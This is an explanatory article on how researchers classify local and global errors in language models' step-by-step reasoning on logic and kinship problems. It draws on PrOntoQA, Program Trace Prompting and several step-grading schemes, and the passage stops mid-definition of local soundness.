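# Local and global errors in language models' step-by-step reasoning on logic and relational problems

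## What counts as a local or a global error in a reasoning trace

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It usually does better on problems that take several inferences if it writes out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. At first, users had to prompt a model to do this, typically by giving it a few worked examples. Developers now also build *reasoning models*, usually using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach them to write long chains of thought before answering.

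Researchers examine a chain of thought by dividing it into steps. The steps and the model's final answer together make up a *trace*. Many evaluations look only at the answer, which is easy to check. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, object that a right answer does not guarantee that the reasoning before it was right. When the answer is wrong, something failed, but we can't tell what from the answer alone. The error may be in a single step or run through most of the trace. It is also possible that every step is correct but the argument as a whole fails to answer the question.

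Most people would call an error local if they could attribute it to one step, and global otherwise, but this distinction is harder to apply than it seems. Logic puzzles and relational problems are useful for seeing why, because in them we can determine almost exactly whether a step follows.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the text of a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. If faithfulness is low, finding the bad step in a trace explains what is wrong with the written argument, but perhaps little about why the model answered as it did.

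### Logic problems and relation problems

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects, their properties and the relations between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out its parts. Constants name particular objects. Predicates stand for properties of one object, such as Cat(x), or relations between objects, such as Parent(x, y) for "x is a parent of y". The quantifiers are ∀x, which means "for all x", and ∃x, which means "there is an x". The sentence "All cats are carnivores" becomes ∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x)), where the arrow means roughly "if … then".

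Premises *entail* a conclusion if no interpretation of the symbols makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid. Likewise, a step in a trace is a *valid step* if it follows from the premises and the steps before it, even if one of those earlier steps is false.

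A proof gets from premises to a conclusion by applying small rules. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) uses a version with the quantifier built in, which derives Carnivore(fae) from ∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x)) and Cat(fae). In English, all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore. Test problems chain several such inferences together, and each one is called a *hop*. If all carnivores are mammals, getting from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" takes two hops.

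*Relational inference* means deriving an unstated relation between things by combining stated ones. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, a benchmark of short family stories, give the example of Alice, who is Bob's mother, and Jim, who is Alice's father. Alice appears in both facts and links them, so Jim is Bob's grandfather. Two relations have composed into a third, by the rule

∀x ∀y ∀z ((Father(x, y) ∧ Mother(y, z)) → Grandfather(x, z)),

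where ∧ means "and". The same pattern covers questions about graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows: if one arrow leads from a to b and another from b to c, then c is reachable from a.

Relational inference is formally part of first-order logic, but a logic puzzle normally states its rules, while a kinship puzzle normally assumes the reader knows them. Strictly speaking, the two facts about Alice do not entail that Jim is Bob's grandfather without a rule for grandfathers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same gap in "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married", which some logicians repair by adding an implicit premise that all bachelors are unmarried. Anyone who grades kinship traces similarly has to count the ordinary kinship rules among the premises.

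### One problem and four ways to fail it

Ann is Bea's mother. Bea is Carl's mother. Carl is Dan's father. What is Ann to Dan?

The answer is great-grandmother, and it takes two hops. A mother's mother is a grandmother, so Ann is Carl's grandmother. A father's grandmother is a great-grandmother, so Ann is Dan's great-grandmother.

Here are four made-up traces that get it wrong. All of them submit the same answer, "grandmother", so an evaluation that reads only answers would score them alike. The single-slip trace runs:

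1. Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother, so Ann is Carl's mother.
2. Ann is Carl's mother and Carl is Dan's father, so Ann is Dan's grandmother.
3. Ann is Dan's grandmother, so Dan is Ann's grandchild.

Answer: grandmother.

Step 1 treats "mother" as a transitive relation, like "ancestor". The reasoning after that is valid, since Ann would be Dan's grandmother if she were Carl's mother. This is a *localised failure*, a wrong answer that a reader can trace to one or a few wrong steps when the other steps are valid. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) gives an example from a real model, which has to combine the relations mother, son, sister and grandmother. The model correctly turns "mother's son" into brother and "brother's sister" into sister. It then writes that a sister's grandmother is a great-grandmother, and gives that as its answer.

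The many-slips trace is messier:

1. Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother, so Ann is Carl's aunt.
2. Bea is Carl's mother and Carl is Dan's father, so Bea is Dan's sister.
3. Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Dan's sister, so Ann is Dan's grandmother.

Answer: grandmother.

Step 2 does not depend on step 1, so its error is new. Step 3 does depend on step 2, but it would be wrong even if step 2 were right, since the mother of Dan's sister would ordinarily be Dan's mother. This example is a *spread failure*, a wrong answer whose trace has errors in many steps. These errors may be separate, as they are here, or later ones may result from an early one.

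In the wrong-question trace, every step is valid:

1. Bea is Carl's mother and Carl is Dan's father, so Bea is Dan's grandmother.
2. Bea is Dan's grandmother, so Dan is Bea's grandchild.

Answer: grandmother.

That is a perfectly good answer to a question about Bea. The wrong-answer trace, by contrast, does all the work that the problem requires and then throws it away:

1. Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother, so Ann is Carl's grandmother.
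2. Ann is Carl's grandmother and Carl is Dan's father, so Ann is Dan's great-grandmother.

Answer: grandmother.

Both are *structural failures*, in which every step is valid but the argument is aimed at the wrong target, ends too early, or does not support the submitted answer. A trace that stopped at "Ann is Carl's grandmother" and submitted "grandmother" for Dan would also be a structural failure.

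*Global failure* is the umbrella term for spread and structural failure. The term is convenient but slightly misleading, because it covers both spread failures, which are full of bad steps, and structural failures, which have none. The literature has no settled vocabulary. Saparov and He write of local and global correctness, while Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, write of local soundness and global sufficiency, and the two distinctions differ slightly. "Faithfulness" also has two uses. Lee and Hockenmaier found that many authors use it to mean only that a text is consistent with the question and the steps before it.

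### Two standards for judging a step

The number of errors in the single-slip trace depends on how a grader checks each step. If each step must follow from the premises and the steps before it, the only error is in step 1. If each step must follow from the three original facts and the kinship rules alone, steps 2 and 3 also fail, because those facts don't imply that Ann is Dan's grandmother or that Dan is her grandchild.

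| Trace | Wrong steps, judged against the premises and earlier steps | Wrong steps, judged against the original premises alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single slip | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Many slips | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wrong question | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Wrong answer | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

When each step is checked only against the original premises, the single-slip trace and the many-slips trace look the same, although the first contains one bad inference and the second contains three. The single-slip trace is therefore a localised failure when bad inferences are counted and a spread failure when steps are checked against the premises, and both classifications are correct. Structural failures pass both tests, so checking individual steps, however carefully, will not find them.

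Researchers use both ways of counting. Examiners face the same choice when marking schoolwork, where "error carried forward" means that a pupil loses marks for a slip only once, not again for everything computed from it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of graded solutions to olympiad mathematics, forbids this. In an example from its grading instructions, step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Graders must mark both steps incorrect, even though 3 + 5 = 8. The paper's reason is that a solution in competitive mathematics has to be right throughout to earn full points.

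In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) instead keep the two counts separate. A *native error* is a fault in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. An *accumulation error* is a step that is valid but has at least one incorrect premise. For each step, they find the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and check the step against only that set. They then follow the links between steps to find valid steps that rest on an incorrect premise. Under this scheme, the single-slip trace has one native error and two accumulation errors. This seems the best of the available schemes, if only because a reader can recover either count from it.

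The rule in *Hard2Verify* is close to judging each step by the original premises alone, but the two give different verdicts when errors cancel out. Suppose the single-slip trace, after wrongly stating that Ann is Carl's mother, continued: "Carl is Dan's father, so Ann is Dan's great-grandmother." This conclusion follows from the original facts, so a grader who only compares conclusions with premises will pass it. Under the *Hard2Verify* rule it fails, because it builds on a bad step. Mukherjee and colleagues would call it a native error, because if Ann were Carl's mother, she would be Dan's grandmother.

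Checking a step against "everything so far" is unreliable when the earlier lines contradict each other, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence. Suppose the kinship rules allow each person only one mother. Step 1 of the single-slip trace, that Ann is Carl's mother, then contradicts the stated fact that Bea is. A program that tested later steps against all the earlier lines would pass any claim, including that Dan is his own uncle. Testing each step only against the few lines it uses mostly avoids this problem.

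### Later steps and step size

Some researchers apply neither standard to steps after the *first error*, the earliest step that is wrong by the standard in use, and leave those steps unjudged. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) leave the correctness of a logical step undefined if it follows an incorrect logical step. They grade facts separately, so a logical step can still count as correct after a factual error. In their example, a model gives one population figure for Texas and a slightly lower one for California, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the comparison counts as logically correct.

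*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a blunter policy of keeping everything up to and including the first incorrect step and discarding the rest. Its human annotators had disagreed mostly about steps after an initial error, as one would expect if they had no agreed standard for judging those steps. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses a mixed rule. A later step is wrong if it treats the earlier error as fact and builds on it, but a step that only restates the reasoning so far can still be correct. In the single-slip trace, step 2 builds on the error, so it would be wrong under this rule. Step 3 only restates step 2 in reverse, so it would probably be counted as correct.

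| Rule for steps after an error | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step given the ones before it | wrong | valid | valid |
| Count every step that inherits the error | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Count later steps that use the error to get further | wrong | wrong | probably passes |
| Leave later logical steps undefined | wrong | no verdict | no verdict |
| Cut the trace at the first error | wrong | dropped | dropped |

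So three short lines of text contain one, two or three errors.

Reasoning models complicate this further because they often revise what they have written. A long chain of thought might claim that Ann is Carl's mother, then observe that Bea is Carl's mother, conclude that Ann must be his grandmother, and finish correctly. Cutting the trace at the first error would discard the correction. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels later steps by two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on a mistake is incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that repairs the mistake, or takes a new and error-free approach, is correct. The first error in a long trace may therefore not be the cause of a wrong answer, since the model may have repaired it and made a different mistake later.

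All of this depends on what counts as a step, and *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus on that in the literature. The main methods it lists are splitting by token or sentence, splitting by paragraph, having the model write special markers between its thoughts, and asking a model to divide up the finished text. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work splits by paragraph, starting a new step at every blank line. This is easy to reproduce, but blank lines reflect how a model learned to format its output as much as how the argument runs. When a model does the splitting, according to the same paper, the divisions change from one attempt to the next and the model may alter the text.

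The choice of step boundaries affects the diagnosis. If the many-slips trace is written as one paragraph, it becomes a single wrong step and looks localised. If the submitted answer is treated as part of the last step of the wrong-answer trace, that step ends "so Ann is Dan's great-grandmother, and the answer is grandmother", which is invalid, so a structural failure becomes a local one. *Hard2Verify* does something similar by design. When a proof overlooks a whole case, the error isn't in any particular sentence, so graders mark the concluding step as incorrect. This rule is sensible for scoring, but it records an omission in the overall argument as an error at one place.

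A step can also skip intermediate inferences. Saparov and He call a step atomic if it takes exactly one application of a deduction rule. Going from "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is a mammal" is not atomic, since it skips the carnivores. A trace that went from the three family facts straight to "great-grandmother" would likewise skip Carl's grandmother. That step is valid because the conclusion follows, but a grader who wants every inference spelled out would object. What counts as one step also depends on the chosen set of rules. Saparov and He treat quantified modus ponens as one rule, but natural deduction, a standard system of proof rules, uses two: one to go from all cats to Fae, and another to draw the conclusion about her.

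An error can therefore be classified as local or global only once researchers have chosen how to judge a step, how large a step is, and how to treat the steps after an error. Two groups could make different but defensible choices for the same traces and report quite different shares of local errors.

### Why the distinction matters

A model that makes mistakes in single steps needs different remedies from one that cannot organise a proof. For the first, it may be enough to supply a missing rule, such as that a mother's mother is a grandmother, to train the model on single inferences, or to check each step and have the model redo those that fail. Checking steps does not catch a trace that addresses the wrong question, or an answer that does not match its trace, because every step can pass. Catching these errors requires comparing the trace with the question and the answer with the trace. Chu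 and colleagues train models on these two links separately from the support for each step. Misclassifying errors can also harm training, because developers use step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the scoring penalises every step that inherits an earlier error, it will penalise valid inferences.

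## Valid steps that lead away from the proof: the PrOntoQA experiments

A reasoning step can be valid and still lead away from the conclusion to be proved. Saparov and He counted such steps in 2022, using artificial logic problems, and later evaluations have borrowed much of their method. The best model they tested seldom broke a rule of inference. Its failed proofs usually first went wrong at a valid step that did not help prove the conclusion.

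### How a problem is built

The problems come from a dataset called PrOntoQA, short for Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering. An ontology here is a small hierarchy of concepts, such as cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and mammals are vertebrates. Concepts can also have properties; for example, carnivores are not herbivorous. A program generates a hierarchy of 3 to 10 concepts and puts an individual somewhere in it ("Fae is a cat"). It then climbs the hierarchy by modus ponens, one hop at a time, for the number of hops the experimenter chose. The conclusion of the last hop becomes a true-or-false question, either as it stands or negated. The hierarchies do not branch, so each problem has exactly one proof, which serves as the reference.

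Fictional ontologies use invented words such as "wumpus", so that a model cannot answer using facts about animals from its training. True ontologies use real concepts with their actual relationships. False ontologies arrange real concepts at random, and so contain statements like "All mammals are cats".

To keep models from answering without reasoning, Saparov and He add a *distractor sentence* about an unrelated concept, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", at a random place in the text. Suppose the question is whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate. Without the distractor, only one sentence in the problem would mention vertebrates, and it would read either "Every … is a vertebrate" or "Every … is not a vertebrate". A model could copy the "is" or "is not" and ignore the rest. On problems without a distractor, OpenAI's InstructGPT gave the right answer almost every time.

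Each prompt contained eight solved problems followed by an unsolved one. The problems took one, three or five hops, and the premises came either in the order the proof uses them or in reverse. Combining these options with three kinds of ontology gives 18 settings for the strongest model, a version of InstructGPT named text-davinci-002. Runs on smaller and older models in the GPT-3 family bring the total to 48 experiments of 400 problems each.

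### Sorting the steps

Because a simple grammar produced the sentences, a program can use the same grammar to parse the model's output into logical formulas. For example, "Fae is a carnivore" becomes Carnivore(fae). The program then looks for a derivation of that formula from the premises and the model's earlier lines, so neither a person nor another language model has to judge the step.

Saparov and He classify each step by its *validity*, *atomicity* and *utility*. A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens, the only rule of inference in the reference proofs. It is broadly valid if it follows only with a further rule, as when a model combines "Cats are carnivores" and "Carnivores are mammals" into "Cats are mammals". Otherwise it is invalid. Atomicity, as before, is whether the step makes a single inference. Utility is whether the step helps the proof, and a step is *misleading*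 if it starts from lines of the reference proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. A step that is strictly valid, atomic and not misleading is *canonical*.

Take the question whether Fae is not herbivorous, and suppose the model has correctly got as far as "Fae is a carnivore".

| What the model writes next | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous. | Canonical | One use of modus ponens, ending at the goal |
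| Every carnivore is a mammal. Fae is a mammal. | Misleading | Equally valid, but being a mammal has no bearing on the question |
| Every carnivore is a cat. | Invalid | Reverses a premise |

A checker that tests only whether steps follow would pass the mammal step.

Saparov and He print one failure in full. Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The correct proof goes up the hierarchy from zumpus through tumpus, wumpus and impus to dumpus, then uses the rule that dumpuses are not hot. The model reaches dumpus correctly, but instead of concluding that Alex is not hot, it continues up the hierarchy to vumpus and then numpus. Both extra steps are valid. The hierarchy ends at numpus, so there is no rule left to apply, and the model invents one, "Numpuses are jompuses". Jompuses are at the bottom of the hierarchy. The model goes from there back up to zumpus, where it began,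 adds that Alex is feisty, and answers "True".

The model failed to take the step the proof needed two hops before it invented the rule about numpuses. That rule is the first invalid line, so looking only for the first invalid line would make the failure seem localised. Deleting the rule and everything after it would still leave a structural failure.

### What went wrong first

In the five-hop experiments with fictional ontologies, 93.2% of the strongest model's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. These figures overlap and do not add up to 100%. The paper gives the same 93.2% for canonical steps, which are only some of the strictly valid ones, and the same 2.4% for non-atomic steps, which by definition include all the broadly valid ones. It is safe to conclude that the great majority of steps were valid and a few in a hundred were not.

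The 93.2% figure partly measures accurate copying, because restating a premise counts as a step. In the reference solution to the Alex problem, six of the eleven sentences copy a line from the problem and only five draw a conclusion.

If invalid steps occurred at random, a rate of 5.9% would still put at least one in about half of all eleven-sentence traces. The percentages alone are therefore not enough to establish that the failures came from choosing the wrong valid steps rather than from making invalid ones.

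Better evidence comes from the first non-canonical step in each incorrect proof, which Saparov and He identified. In the strongest model's incorrect proofs, this was far more often a valid, atomic but misleading step than any other type. Smaller models more often first departed from the proof by taking an invalid step or skipping one. As model size increased, those errors became rarer and misleading steps became the usual first departure.

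Some correct proofs contain misleading steps, and some even contain invalid ones, so the model could recover from both. The longer it had strayed from the proof, the less likely it was to return. This pattern fits the idea that misleading steps cause failures but does not prove it, since Saparov and He compared finished traces and did not alter them. A more direct test would replace the misleading step with a step from the correct proof and let the model continue.

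*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of research on language model reasoning, summarises the finding as steps whose utility is "often low". Whether that is fair depends on how one counts useless steps. Few steps are labelled "misleading", but the label applies only to the step where the model leaves the reference proof. "Alex is a numpus" is as useless as "Alex is a vumpus", yet it counts as canonical because the model had already left the proof.

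### Right answers and right proofs

Saparov and He also asked whether they needed to read the proofs or could have relied on the true-or-false answers alone. They count a proof as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, whatever else the trace contains. The strictest of their four measures allows only canonical steps, while the most lenient also allows skipped steps and broadly valid ones.

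Across the 48 experiments, answer accuracy tracked the most lenient measure best and the strictest poorly. Saparov and He conclude that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning here, and that the strictest measure probably underrates the models because it penalises harmless shortcuts.

This is good evidence that answer accuracy can be used to rank settings and models, since each point in the comparison is an average over 400 problems. It is much weaker evidence about any single problem, because a model has an even chance of guessing right. It also depends on the distractors, because without them InstructGPT could answer almost perfectly by matching words, and a high score would have been little evidence that its proofs were correct.

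### Could the models not plan?

Saparov and He conclude that language models can make individual deductions but have difficulty with *proof planning*. When several valid steps are available, the models do not explore the options systematically.

Results from the hardest setting, with five hops, fictional words and premises in reverse order, partly support this. The strongest model proved 54.5% of the conclusions there. Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 problems each. In one, they sampled 40 chains of thought per problem and kept the proof with the most support, weighted by the probability the model gave it. With this method, the model proved 56%. On the problems it got wrong, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so a wider search for probable text would not have helped.

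The other remedy was to change the solved examples. The original examples always went straight to the goal, so they never showed a model how to abandon a line of reasoning and go back. The new ones included wrong turns followed by recoveries, and the score with them was 55%. With only 100 problems, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

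The word "planning" fits these problems poorly because they require so little of it. In an unbranched hierarchy, a model at any concept has roughly two options, to state the concept's property or move up to the next concept. It can solve every problem without exploration by stating the property if it is the one in the question and moving up otherwise. In the Alex problem, the model was one step from the goal and went past it, and the other failed example in the paper, about whether Polly is angry, has the same form. The experiments show most directly that the model's choice of next step depended too little on the question. That is a serious flaw for a 2022 model, but it doesn't show that the model cannot search among alternatives.

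The model did much better with true ontologies than with fictional ones, and its accuracy did not fall between three hops and five. Saparov and He attribute this to real-world knowledge, which lets the model skip hops. The solved examples may also have helped, because Saparov and He wrote only three true ontologies by hand. If the program draws evenly from the three, at least one of the eight examples will use the same ontology as the test problem about 96% of the time. Either way, the forks in the hierarchy are the same as in the fictional problems, so a general inability to plan cannot be the whole explanation for the model's errors on those problems.

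The original PrOntoQA also tests only one rule, modus ponens. In 2023 Saparov, He and several colleagues released PrOntoQA-OOD, which extends the dataset to six rules and to proofs that combine them. Four of the rules are fairly mechanical: modus ponens, joining two statements with "and", splitting such a statement, and weakening a statement with "or". The other two, proof by cases and proof by contradiction, require more planning because the prover has to suppose something that is not among the premises and know what to do with it.

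Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, tested small open models on this dataset and found the same two rules difficult. Proof by cases became feasible between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and proof by contradiction between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. When they trained six of the smallest models on worked proofs, performance improved markedly only on the four mechanical rules. The two difficult rules also produce the longest proofs, so these failures may reflect proof length rather than another planning deficit. The size thresholds are also uncertain, because the models just below them appear to be versions of GPT-2, which had room for only three worked examples, while the others had eight.

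### A perfect score, and harder problems

The five-hop fictional problems became a standard test after Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) chose them in *Logic-LM* as the hardest part of PrOntoQA. By 2025 they were no longer hard. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered all 500 correctly. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored about 99%, so training on long chains of thought cannot be the only reason for the improvement.

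These scores measure whether the answers are correct, not the quality of the proofs. A model is very unlikely to answer 500 true-or-false questions correctly by guessing, but it could get them all right without choosing well at any point where several valid steps are available. Each hierarchy has at most ten concepts, so a long chain of thought has room to list everything that is true of Alex and then look for the answer in the list. By the 2022 criteria, such a trace would contain misleading steps but still reach the right answer. There is some sign that the reasoning itself improved. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a theorem prover (a program that searches for formal proofs) to check traces on PrOntoQA-OOD and two other datasets, and found reasoning models more coherent than general models with similar answer accuracy.

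Testing whether the planning failure has gone requires problems in which the wrong branch looks as good as the right one for several steps. The usual measure is *lookahead*, the number of steps a search must explore to determine which first step leads to the goal. PrOntoQA has a lookahead of only one.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, He and others, 2024) explains why a larger lookahead is difficult. To avoid a wrong turn, a model may have to work out which branch reaches the goal within the computation that produces the next line. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned to do this when they were trained only on carefully balanced search problems. One trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14, but no higher. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. Letting the networks write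 out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, including Saparov, 2025) tests full-sized reasoning models on such problems. The problems use "if A then B" facts much like those in PrOntoQA, but with real forks, and the model only has to give the next step of the proof. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse at lookaheads somewhere between 10 and 64. With two or four branches to choose from, it settled at about chance.

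Models still seem to fail at planning, but on problems that need a deeper search. In 2022 a model could miss a goal that was one step away, while by 2025 comparable failures appeared only when the search was at least ten steps deep. That is a large improvement, but it also means that a perfect score on PrOntoQA is little evidence of how a model will do on problems with deeper forks.

The failures may also have changed in kind. Rameshkumar and colleagues read some of R1's reasoning on an equivalent task, finding a path through a graph. Most often, R1 had overlooked a connection stated in the problem and then continued quite consistently down the wrong branch. This resembles the Alex trace, in which a series of good steps also led in the wrong direction. However, InstructGPT chose another rule when the right one was available, while R1 misread the problem during its search, an error that calls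 for more careful reading rather than better planning.

In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) had reasoning models write proofs about ontologies in OWL, a format widely used for real-world ontologies. Some models did well overall but were still limited on complex cases. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) report nearly the reverse of the 2022 pattern, with the strongest models often choosing a good strategy for a proof but making mistakes in carrying it out. Their hardest tasks, including those that require reasoning about many combinations at once, remain far from solved.

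## How often every step is right and the answer still wrong

A program could grade the PrOntoQA proofs because a program had also written the problems. For most questions, somebody has to read the traces. Two groups of researchers have done this to separate wrong steps from wrong arguments, one in 2024 on a mixed set of puzzles and the other in 2026 on questions about short texts. Most wrong answers came with at least one wrong step, but 22% in the 2024 study and 27% in the 2026 study had none. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the groups defined a wrong step differently.

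### Steps written as function calls

Program Trace Prompting, a method from 2024, makes the model mark where each reasoning step ends and which earlier lines that step uses. An ordinary chain of thought does not mark these. The prompt contains part of a Python program, which names a few functions and describes their inputs and outputs but omits their code. It also includes worked examples that log every function call with its inputs and output. The prompt ends with a new problem and an instruction to predict what the program would print. No program runs, so the model must generate every output itself, and the result is still a chain of thought in a stricter format.

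One of the tasks is to decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", the correct trace is:

1. `analyze_sentence` takes the sentence and returns "Santi Cazorla" and "scored a touchdown".
2. `sport_for` takes "Santi Cazorla" and returns "soccer".
3. `sport_for` takes "scored a touchdown" and returns "American football and rugby".
4. `consistent_sports` takes "soccer" and "American football and rugby" and returns False.

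Answer: no.

The developers of the method call an error *local* if a step returns the wrong output for its inputs. If step 2 returned "American football", step 4 would find the two sports consistent, and the answer would wrongly be "yes". They call an error *non-local* if every output is right for its inputs but the model combined the steps wrongly, for example by giving a step the wrong inputs. If steps 1 to 3 were correct but step 4 took "soccer" and "soccer", it would correctly return True for those inputs, and the answer would again wrongly be "yes". Copying a value from the wrong place, as in this example, was the most common non-local error.

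Whether an error counts as local depends partly on the format. In ordinary prose, the same slip might read "Cazorla plays soccer, and a touchdown is a soccer score, so the sentence is plausible", which most graders would mark as a wrong step. The function format separates choosing the inputs from computing the output, and only a mistake in computing the output counts as local. Some non-local errors would therefore count as local in prose, but others, such as leaving out a necessary step, would be non-local in any format.

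### Eighteen traces

The developers tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. They read every trace in their development set that ended in a wrong answer and marked the first clearly wrong output. If they found none, they labelled the error non-local. Of all the traces, 11.7% ended in a wrong answer. Among those, 77.8% had a local error and 22.2% had only a non-local one.

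These percentages come from very few traces. The non-local error rates for individual tasks are 3.3%, 13.3% and 23.3%, or one, four and seven out of 30, so each task seems to have contributed 30 traces, for a total of 690. If so, 81 traces had wrong answers, of which 63 contained a wrong output and 18 did not. Even if the 81 were a random sample, the true non-local share could be from about 15% to 32%.

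| Task | Non-local errors in 30 traces | Average steps | Variety of step sequences (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages (closing a string of brackets) | 7 | 42.7 | 4.00 |
| Formal fallacies | 4 | 12.3 | 4.15 |
| Geometric shapes | 4 | 17.1 | 1.76 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 1 | 26.2 | 1.09 |
| Date understanding | 1 | 11.3 | 1.19 |
| Penguins in a table | 1 | 3.6 | 1.20 |
| The other 17 tasks | 0 | 3.0 to 47.8 | 0 to 4.83 |

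Three tasks account for 15 of the 18 errors. One of them, formal fallacies, involves judging whether an argument is deductively valid, so it is the closest in the collection to first-order logic. Its rate of 13.3% comes from errors in four of 30 traces, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5% or as high as 30%. Three other tasks also require logical or relational inference: working out who is lying, putting objects in order, and evaluating expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". The developers found no non-local errors in the 90 traces from these three tasks.

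They suggested that non-local errors occur when the method shown in the worked examples is hard to learn. To test this, they removed the inputs and outputs from each trace, leaving only the sequence of function names, and measured how much the sequences varied within a task. Their measure was entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a task's traces that have sequence i. If every trace calls the same functions in the same order, H is zero. Across the 23 tasks, they report a correlation of 0.51 between entropy and the rate of non-local errors, and only 0.04 between the average number of steps and that rate. Variety would then matter and length would not.

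The reported correlation for length does not match the published data. Recalculating from the task-by-task results gives 0.51 for variety, as reported, but also 0.51 for length. Both correlations depend heavily on the bracket task, which has long and varied traces and the most errors. Without it they fall to 0.38 for variety and 0.16 for length, and with 22 tasks neither is clearly different from zero. The two tasks with the most varied sequences, word sorting and Boolean expressions, had no non-local errors. The developers' explanation is plausible, but these data give little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that long traces offer more chances to go wrong.

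### Does a step depend only on its inputs?

Blaming an error on one step assumes that the step is a separate unit. The developers call a step *modular* if its output depends only on the function and its inputs, and not on anything else earlier in the trace. In symbols, step i is modular if

P(Yᵢ | Fᵢ, Xᵢ) = P(Yᵢ | F₁…Fᵢ, X₁…Xᵢ, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁),

where F is the function, X its inputs and Y its output. To test a step, they had the model perform it alone, put the new output back into the trace and let the model write the rest. If the step is modular, this should not change the traces on average.

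In the sports task, one step failed this test badly. The developers altered `consistent_sports` so that it took only one of the two sports it was supposed to compare. The model still answered 187 of 190 questions correctly, two more than with the proper version, presumably because it could read the missing sport earlier in the trace. When they made the model perform the altered step from its one input alone, the output matched the original only 57% of the time. Final accuracy was still 97.4%. The model had often called `consistent_sports` again with the whole trace in view and got it right. The only sign of the disruption was that the average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65.

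In the altered task, a grader would therefore find steps whose outputs are right but not supported by their listed inputs, although the model had the information it needed. This is a small case of low faithfulness that counting right answers would not detect.

Non-modular steps seem to be uncommon. Of 25 steps from 12 language tasks, three showed a detectable change. One was the proof step in formal fallacies, where interrupting and restarting the trace may itself have caused the change. Among the algorithmic tasks, the developers found good evidence against modularity for only one step, which evaluated negations. This kind of test can show that a step is not modular, but not that it is. On 16 steps that a program could check, the model was right 97.5% of the time within a trace and 91.0% when it performed the step alone, so the surrounding text seems to help.

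A fixed format also lets a program look for missing steps. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to write traces of this kind and wrote automatic checks for them. In one task, the model has to apply a list of medical scoring rules to a patient's notes and add up the points. One check compares the number of rules with the number of rule evaluations in the trace. About 14% of traces failed this check. Of those, 21% had the right answer, compared with 47% of the traces that passed. Based on these figures, traces that failed the check account for about a fifth of the wrong answers. Skipping a rule may not have caused all of those errors, since a long list of rules is harder in other ways too.

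In a similar task that used formulas instead of rules, Leng and colleagues found wrong arithmetic in 49% of traces. Accuracy was almost the same with the wrong arithmetic (84%) as without it (83%), probably because the grading allows small numerical deviations. Checking the overall structure turned up fewer errors than checking individual steps, but those errors probably did matter.

### The local-global gap

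Chu and colleagues study ordinary numbered prose rather than function calls. They give a model a question and a set of passages D as evidence, and instruct it to write a trace with steps s₁ to s_T before its answer. They define three properties of the response y.

A step is sound if the evidence and the preceding steps support it, in which case ℓ = 1; otherwise ℓ = 0. *Local soundness* is the product over all steps with any substance,

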